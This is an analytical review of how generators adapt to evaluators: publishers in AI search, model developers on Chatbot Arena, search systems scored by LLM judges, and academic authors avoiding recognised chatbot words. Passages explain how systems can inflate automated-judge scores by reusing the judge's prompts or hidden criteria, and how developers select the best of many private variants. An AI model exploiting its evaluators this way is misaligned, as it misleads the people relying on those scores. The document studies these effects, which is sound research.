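AI search tools write an answer and cite some sources, so publishers compete for citations as well as rank. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models documents, questions and answers as points in space. The answer is a weighted average of the system's own knowledge and the k documents closest to the question. A publisher's utility rises with its share of attribution and falls as it moves away from its original document.

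In ordinary search, publishers aim at a fixed query. Here they aim at the answer, which moves when they edit. Dekel and colleagues compare three ways to divide attribution among n publishers. The first gives everything to the document closest to the answer. The second, softmax, gives closer documents a larger share. The third is linear:

share = 1/n + m × (others' average distance from the answer − own distance),

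where m sets how much closeness counts.

| Rule | All documents feed the answer (k = n) | Only the closest ones do (k < n) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all | May have no equilibrium; rarely settled in simulations | May have no equilibrium; rarely settled in simulations |
| Softmax | Can cycle; settled in every simulation | Can cycle; settled less often |
| Linear | Always settles | Can cycle; settled less often |

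The proof for the linear rule assumes that publishers move one at a time, and only when they gain more than some minimum. It uses a potential function that rises with each such move. With more than two publishers, this function includes a term that grows as their documents become more alike, because a publisher who moves towards the other documents also moves towards an answer that averages them. The rule that guarantees stability therefore also gives publishers some incentive to herd, limited only by the penalty for departing from their original text.

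The guarantee also fails in the most common case. AI search tools usually retrieve a few documents from a very large collection, so k is far below n. A small edit can move a document into or out of the retrieved group, changing the answer abruptly.

In most of the simulations, winner-takes-all produced more relevant answers and citations than the other two rules, even though publishers kept changing their documents, so the stable rule is not always best for users. Publishers did worse under winner-takes-all because they had to move further from what they originally wanted to write. These simulations used five publishers and points in two dimensions, and a real language model doesn't simply average its sources.

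### Do LLM rankers favour LLM-written text?

An LLM ranker might place machine-written text higher regardless of its content. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, cite two earlier studies that found this bias. The paper's own experiments support the narrower claim that rewriting documents with a language model raised their rank more when the ranker used the same model than when it used a different one.

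They also scored rankers on how good the top-ranked document was compared with the best one available, where 100 is perfect. LLM rankers averaged 92.8 when all the documents were human-written and 89.8 when human and machine-written documents competed. This drop probably isn't evidence of the general bias, because rankers that only match words fell almost as much, from 92.6 to 90.1, and there is no obvious reason why they would favour a language model's style. The human-only lists were also shorter, with two or three documents rather than five, which makes it easier to put the best one first.

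Machine-written text may also deserve a higher rank, since crowd workers in the CSP experiments judged more of the language models' documents to be valid. A better test would compare human-written and machine-written versions of the same content. The experiments by Nachimovsky and colleagues don't separate style from content in this way, so they support a same-model advantage more than a general preference for machine-written text.

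Even that narrower advantage would give publishers a reason to write with whatever model the search engine uses. Once they all did, none would have an advantage over the others, but a publisher who went back to writing without a model would still drop in the ranking.

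## Leaderboards: developers, voters and automated judges

Developers of language models also compete for rankings, tuning their models to score better on public leaderboards. Leaderboard operators can respond by changing how they score models, so both sides adapt, whereas the ranking functions in most of the search experiments stayed fixed.

### How votes become ratings

The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, started in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. By June 2026, the site had over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

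Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead 51.4%. The fit can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters also respond to presentation. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, added style to the model:

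log-odds that A beats B = score(A) − score(B) + γ·z.

Here z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ lists the weights that best fit the votes. For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which LMSYS then normalizes. Adding 20 words to a 20-word answer therefore matters much more than adding 20 words to a 500-word one.

Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally strong, one extra unit of normalized length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to 43 rating points. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

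The weights describe a correlation. LMSYS acknowledges that some long answers win because they contain more useful reasoning, and in those cases the adjustment may remove credit for substance. The adjustment also covers only the listed features, so a developer can still raise a model's score through others. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and they extended the adjustment to emoji and sentiment. Developers may have moved to a style that the first adjustment missed, but training on human preferences could have made models more expressive even if developers weren't responding to the adjustment.

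### Choosing the best of many private variants

In April 2025, Meta provided a clearer case of tuning for the leaderboard. It had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer. They added the publicly released version to the site and revised their rules.

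Soon afterwards, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presented an audit covering 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. A developer could keep these results private and publish only the best variant.

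Choosing the best result inflates a rating even if the variants are identical, because each measured rating includes some luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. The gap is only about one standard error, so it isn't evidence of a real difference. But a developer who can publish the higher of two ratings this noisy still gains about 6 points on average.

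The effect of testing many variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

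Luck alone could produce a gain of that size. If the ratings of 50 identical variants each have a standard error of 5 points, the highest will be about 11 points too high on average. Votes cast after the release dilute this error gradually. If Arena pools 2,000 of them with 3,000 from testing, about 6.6 of the 11 points remain.

If voters really prefer some variants, new votes won't remove the gain from choosing the favourite. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Arena considers it useful to help developers find their best model, and LMArena had called optimizing models for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is true to the extent that people vote for better answers, but the weight on length suggests that they also vote for longer ones.

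### Access to votes and prompts

Entering more models also gives a developer more data, because a company that hosts its own model sees every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data, Google 19.2%, and all 124 models with downloadable weights together 38.6%. Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models and put the open models' share at 40.9%, which is close to the paper's 38.6%. They mainly disagree about which models to call open.

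To test how useful the data are, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures. They gave each version the prompts in ArenaHard, a set of 500 from the site, and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
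| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They interpret the pattern as overfitting to the leaderboard. But getting better at conversation wouldn't necessarily raise a multiple-choice score, so the flat MMLU results don't rule out real improvement. Arena also pointed out that GPT-4o, not human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment therefore shows that the data help a model score higher with an LLM judge on this kind of prompt, but it gives only indirect evidence about human votes.

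Recent data may be especially useful because users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Over longer periods, the mix of prompts changes. The non-English share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model removed from the site early keeps a rating based mostly on the older mix. In a simulation with four models, removing one before the mix changed altered the ranking of the others.

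### Rule changes since the audit

The operators changed the scoring repeatedly over the next year and a half. The table draws on Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and, for November 2026, on Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which republishes Arena's announcements.

| Date | Change | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Discards most copies of very common prompts, about 10% of votes | Repeated prompts |
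| July 2025 | Gives less weight to votes on models that appear often | Unequal exposure |
| September 2025 | Removes voters with anomalous voting patterns | Arbitrary votes |
| May 2026 | Adjusts some votes for the answer's position and for the company behind earlier answers in the chat | Biases in votes collected during ordinary chats |
| September–October 2026 | Gives AI agents credit for avoiding mistakes | Two older measures gave credit only for recovering from mistakes |
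| November 2026 | Drops a measure of calls to non-existent tools | Leading models now rarely make this error |

Most of these changes correct flaws in measurement, and only some respond to developers' behaviour. The last one was made because nearly every leading model passed the measure, so it could no longer rank them.

The rules on private testing have changed less. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (May 2025) labelled a rating "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. In September 2025, the operators extended a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release, until it had enough new votes. The latest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers who want a rating at an early public launch on the site to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. They may still test several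 variants privately and withdraw them. Arena has therefore not adopted the two main recommendations of Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every score and to limit private variants to a fixed number, such as three at a time.

Arena has also partly automated the voting. In July 2026, it introduced AutoEval, a reward model trained on past votes that rates new models until enough people have voted. On models released after its training data ended, AutoEval's ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. Those models came out before AutoEval launched, so the test doesn't measure how accurate it will be once developers tune their models to score well on it.

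### A judge inside the systems it scores

Researchers who evaluate search systems already face this problem. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes how an LLM judge can lose its validity without anyone changing it. Researchers first find that the judge agrees with human assessors on existing systems, and developers then build the same judge, or a similar one, into new systems, for example to reorder search results. This improves the systems, but the judge's score now partly measures how closely a system follows the judge. The earlier agreement with human assessors was measured on systems that didn't use the judge.

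Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated this process with 75 search systems from TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations. UMBRELA, an LLM judge, had graded the passages the systems found. Its ranking of the systems closely matched the human one, and other researchers had concluded that it could replace human assessors. Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's grades to reorder every system's results, then scored the new rankings with the same grades.

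The table shows how well the judge's ranking matched the human ranking before and after this change. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, after reordering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Across the top 60, the share of pairs that the judge and people ranked differently rose from 8% to 18%. But agreement among the leading systems was poor even before the reordering, so circularity explains only part of the problem there. The negative figure for the top five is weak evidence. It means that the judge and people disagreed on seven of the ten pairs, and two random rankings would disagree on at least that many about a quarter of the time. Reordering also brought the systems closer in quality,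 which makes them harder for any evaluator to rank. In addition, people had judged only 27 queries.

The inflated scores are stronger evidence. After reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when judged by UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when judged by human assessors.

Part of the gain was real, since reordering also consistently raised the scores that human assessors gave. A team from the University of Waterloo submitted two systems to TREC that show the difference between real and circular gains. For the first, the team used an LLM to reorder a standard system's results. This raised the system from 9th place to 4th with human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with the automated judge, so the two largely agreed. The second system, designed to exploit automated judging, came 5th with the judge but 28th with human assessors.

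### How much it helps to know the criteria

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a system can gain from knowing how a judge works. The system, Crucible, finds documents and writes a report with citations. The judge checks whether the report contains facts from a list and whether the citations support its sentences. People wrote the lists for all 19 test topics without help from a language model.

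| What Crucible knew | Effect on the judge's scores |
| --- | --- |
| The general form of the evaluation | 16% to 100% higher than a similar system built for a different evaluation |
| The judge's prompts, which it used to filter out unsupported citations | Citation support rose by 18% to 20% |
| The list of facts | The share of facts covered rose by 44% to 59% |
| The prompts and the list | 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 on the share of facts covered, relevance, concision and citation support |

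The first comparison is the least informative, because the two systems differ in other ways too. Giving Crucible the whole list is an extreme case, but a system can guess some of the facts on it. For a topic about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible came up with a question from the hidden list, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. Guessing should be easier when a language model drafts the list and people only edit it.

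A report that covers every fact the assessors wanted might also be a better report. The researchers compared a report on the Roundup topic from the basic system with one from a system that used both the list and the judge's prompts, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the second report's citations more trustworthy.

At TREC in 2025, filtering citations with the judge's prompts raised citation support scores from 0.83 to 0.99 when the same judge did the scoring. All the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate TREC task where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80, a much wider range. The tasks differed, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

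### Judges that favour related models

A judge may favour a system because both use the same model, even if the system's developers never tried to exploit the judge. Dietz cites Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found in 2024 that LLM judges recognize and favour their own outputs. Those outputs may also be better, so Dietz points to a statistical method by Spiliopoulou and colleagues for isolating a judge's bias towards itself and related models.

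Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that LLM judges also favour search systems that rank documents with an LLM. The judge and the ranker probably make similar mistakes about which documents are relevant. The bias can't be a preference for the ranker's prose, because a ranker only puts existing documents in order. It therefore differs from the possible preference of LLM rankers for machine-written text.

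Using judges from different companies should help if their mistakes differ. In November 2026, Arena began using judges from several labs to detect unauthorized or deceptive behaviour by AI agents, and it counts a failure only when a majority agree. According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, the rankings stayed broadly the same. A majority vote still can't correct a mistake that most judges share.

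### Fresh human judgments in every cycle

Dietz concludes that researchers should collect new human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle and recheck the judge against them. Dietz argues that developers can build other safeguards, such as varied prompts or groups of judges, into their systems, but can't reuse human judgment in the same way.

Developers can, however, train a reward model to imitate human judgment, as they do in RLHF and as Arena did for AutoEval. New human judgments are still useful because they can reveal where the model fails to match them. Having people judge current systems' outputs also avoids the gap in the Red Queen system's labels, which covered only human-written papers.

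The cost depends on who does the judging. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, AI labs pay doctors, lawyers and other experts $60 to $200 an hour to grade answers. If an expert takes ten minutes to compare two answers, a thousand comparisons would cost $10,000 to $33,000. Showing that two models 10 rating points apart really differ would take about 4,600 direct comparisons, or $46,000 to $155,000. As the leading systems become more alike, the cost rises with the inverse square of the rating gap, so halving the gap quadruples it.

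Arena's voters are unpaid, but they aren't a substitute for experts. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking of the answers. Arena found only a weak correlation between a model's popularity and its factual accuracy, and most top models lost points as the ranking gave accuracy more weight. Collecting new votes in every cycle would therefore not correct errors that voters routinely miss. The fact-checker is also an automated judge, so developers could build a similar one into their models, and people would need to keep checking it too.

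Human standards may also shift. In its description of AutoEval, Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and says that users' expectations change, but it doesn't report how much. Any shift can't be measured from changes in the ratings alone, because the voters, prompts and models have changed too. In November 2026, Arena began anchoring its scores for AI agents to a set of established models so that a model's score doesn't drop just because the average rises, but users' standards can still change under this method.

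Researchers could test directly whether voters' tastes have changed by showing today's voters pairs of answers from earlier years and comparing their choices with the original votes. The answers would be the same, so a consistent difference would have to come from the voters, though not necessarily from their exposure to AI. Choosing voters with backgrounds similar to those of the original voters would help separate a change in taste from a change in who votes.

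## Academic writing: how authors and readers reacted to chatbot style

Academic papers are public, dated, and go back long before chatbots, so they can show how writing changed once chatbots arrived. Here the generator is the authors, many of whom write with a language model, and the evaluator is their readers, including the reviewers who decide what gets published. Researchers have mostly tracked both by counting words, because early versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used some words far more often than people did.

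### Measuring excess words

In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from studies of pandemic deaths, which compare the actual number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They counted how many of 14.4 million biomedical abstracts in the PubMed database contained each word, and extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's use in 2024. In the first half of 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The more common word "potential" appeared in an extra 4.5% of all abstracts.

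During the Covid pandemic, the excess words were nearly all content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 they were nearly all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. The share of abstracts with at least one of 222 rarer style words was 11 percentage points higher than expected, so Kobak and colleagues concluded that chatbots had processed at least 10% of abstracts.

The true share could be higher, since a chatbot can revise an abstract without adding any of these words. It could also be lower if authors had begun to use the words unaided. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) had already noted that authors who use a chatbot for other tasks may pick up its habits.

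Language Log's *The evolving PubMed landscape* suggests that a change in the mix of journals in PubMed is another cause. It probably isn't the main one, because *Delving Into PubMed Records* found that 103 of 135 suspected chatbot terms were unusually common in 2024, while most of 84 ordinary academic phrases showed no remarkable change.

### Words that fell after researchers named them

In March and April 2024, two papers by Liang and colleagues listed words typical of ChatGPT, including "intricate", "meticulous", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta tracked such words in 1.29 million abstracts posted between January 2018 and December 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers can share papers without waiting for a journal. The listed words began to decline in April 2024, and "delve" fell too. But "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT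 also uses heavily, kept rising, and "is" and "are", which it tends to use sparingly, kept falling.

Geng and Trotta think authors kept using chatbots but removed the words that had gained a bad reputation. "Significant" is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. Also, fewer people had seen the paper that linked it to ChatGPT, which had 11 citations when they checked, compared with 87 and 58 for the other two papers.

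Researchers might have happened to pick words that were about to go out of fashion anyway. To avoid this problem, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, selected words by how much their frequency changed. For each of nine overlapping three-year periods, they took the 100 words whose frequency in computer science abstracts had changed most from the first year to the second, then counted the style words that rose by at least half and later fell at least 5% from their peak. Between late 2022 and late 2025, an average of 26.4 words met both conditions, nearly half of the style words on the list. The average was below 1 in every earlier period.

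### Authors or newer models?

The chatbots could also have caused the fall. Another group of researchers attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall had already started by then. The timing is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't start the fall, but newer models could still have prolonged it.

In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found strong signs that they did. The researchers had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and compared the models' preferences with arXiv papers up to early 2026. Newer models had largely abandoned "delve" and "intricate". In real abstracts, "together" became much rarer and then rapidly more common, which matches a difference between older and newer models. Reputation can hardly explain this, since few readers would take "together" as a sign of a chatbot. "Via"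 and "beyond", which newer models tend to put in titles, did not rise clearly above their earlier trends until 2025.

The next table, from *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), shows the share of abstracts that contain each word in journals from MDPI, a large open-access publisher.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
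| pivotal | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| comprehensive | 3.1% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

Geng and Trotta named "crucial", "comprehensive" and "enhance" in a 2024 paper. The next year, "crucial" became less common and the other two became more common, so being named doesn't determine whether a word's use rises or falls.

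Word counts alone can't show whether an author stopped using a chatbot, edited its output, switched to a newer model or had a careful copy editor. Hiding the old markers takes very little effort. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use four of the listed words, it used them much less but still revised the whole abstract.

### Fewer marked words, more chatbot use

Jagadeesan and colleagues show in a theoretical model that penalizing chatbot style can increase chatbot use. Suppose an author's own draft contains two suspicious phrases and a chatbot's draft contains six. Each phrase lowers quality by 1 point, but the chatbot's arguments are worth 3 points more, so the author's draft is better (−2 against −3). Editing takes 3.5 points of effort plus half a point per phrase, so removing all six phrases from the chatbot's draft would take 6.5 points of effort to gain 6 points of quality,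 which isn't worthwhile.

Now suppose that readers reject any paper with a suspicious phrase. Both drafts then need editing. Most of that effort goes into checking the draft, however many suspicious phrases it has, so the chatbot's extra phrases no longer matter much. After editing, the author's draft is worth −4.5 and the chatbot's −3.5, so the author switches to the chatbot. In other cases, the penalty leads authors to use a chatbot less and lose its better arguments, which can lower quality. In the model, the penalty never makes suspicious phrases more common, so someone who only counted them would think the penalty had worked in both cases.

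Broader evidence is consistent with authors continuing to use words that chatbots favour. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 such words in arXiv papers and found that their combined rate rose by 128% in abstracts and 131% in the body of papers between 2015 and 2025. If authors had mainly removed these words from abstracts, the part most people read, the rate there should have risen noticeably less than in the body.

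*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) studied the full text of 14,262 papers from the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Chatbot marker words peaked around 2024 and then became less common. The prose became harder to read, but that trend began before any of the authors could have used a chatbot. Vocabulary became more varied. Papers had shared more and more phrasing since 2021, but the amount returned to its historical level in 2026. At least at this conference, papers show no sign of collapsing onto a single style.

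### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Spontaneous speech is better evidence than writing that people's own language has changed, because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found "significant" becoming more common in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers often prepare those talks in writing.

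*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended to April 2026) used 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged unscripted. It compared "delve" with a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, chosen to match the earlier trend in "delve". In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). In sports podcasts, it was slightly below.

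Use of "delve" then fell below the comparison, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in a sample covering all topics (interval 7% to 57%). Speakers were more likely avoiding the word deliberately than copying newer models, which also use it less than people do. Copying would probably have reduced other words that ChatGPT disfavours, but Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in them. The avoidance was selective, since "meticulous" and "showcase" remained above their comparisons even though researchers had publicly listed "meticulous" and "showcasing" as chatbot words.

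Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two randomly chosen synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up words without realizing it, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would persist if the word had a bad reputation.

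### Changes in opinions and meaning

Writing assistants can influence people's opinions as well as their wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both the opinions they expressed in their writing, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

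In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

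A second comparison avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using the same expert feedback the students had used for their own revisions. The students rarely changed the frequency of any part of speech by more than 5%. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. They also shifted the essays' meaning in the same direction, sometimes changing the conclusion. The students did not see these revisions and might have rejected them.

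Reviewers use chatbots too, which changes the standard authors have to meet. A detector classified 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated, although the conference had banned such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 of these AI reviews with human reviews of the same papers. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The AI reviews were also more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, while human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity. If authors adapt to AI reviews, they will have less reason to write clearly.

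### Frequent users recognize the style

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested how well people can identify AI-generated articles. Nine people first read 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The five who often used chatbots for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as AI. The other four identified 56.7% and mislabeled 51.7%, which is close to chance, though they felt nearly as confident.

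The five frequent users went on to read 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong only once. They could still recognise AI text after it had been paraphrased. They relied most on words typical of AI, such as "crucial", followed by formulaic sentences and structure. One who relied heavily on vocabulary did worse on text from Claude, because its typical words were less familiar. Another missed every article that OpenAI's o1-pro had written with instructions to sound human.

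The sample is tiny. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five people because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer, so not every heavy user will be this good. The articles were also journalism, not research papers. But the gap between the groups is large enough to suggest that practice with chatbots helps people recognize the chatbots' style.

### Exposure can work in both directions

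In the model of co-evolving preferences described earlier, tastes always move towards what people see. That fits the picture game, where almost nobody noticed the synonyms, but not "delve", which people ended up using less than they would have without ChatGPT.

Both results make sense if the response depends on recognition. Suppose that each exposure to a word raises its appeal by b for readers who don't associate it with chatbots and lowers it by c for those who do. If a share q of readers make the association, the average effect is

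(1 − q)·b − q·c,

which becomes negative once q exceeds b/(b + c). If the dislike is three times as strong as the liking, it takes only a quarter of readers. Exposure also raises q, because people who see a lot of chatbot prose learn to spot it. A loop could therefore begin by reinforcing a style and later restrain it. For a word like "significant", q may stay near zero, and the word keeps spreading.

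This hypothesis fits the evidence, but no study here has measured b, c or q. The podcast study measured what people say, and Russell and colleagues tested recognition, so neither measured what people like or dislike. A much better test would follow the same readers over several years and record what they read and which words they think of as chatbot style.

Human preferences may also have led models to overuse "delve" in the first place. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025) found no evidence that model architecture or training data caused the overuse, but its comparisons between models were consistent with a role for RLHF. In its online experiment, participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other overused words. They may already have known the word's reputation, in which case it is too late to learn from new raters what the original ones liked.

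When people reject one chatbot word, others that the models now use more often take its place, so writing doesn't return to its earlier state. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) searched English abstracts from 2026 for unexpectedly common words and found "foundational", "reconfigured" and "conceptualizes", which are not on the usual 2024 lists of chatbot words. Use of "delve" has risen and fallen only once, which isn't enough to call it a cycle. The word might return when readers no longer associate it with chatbots, or stay rare because the models have stopped using it.
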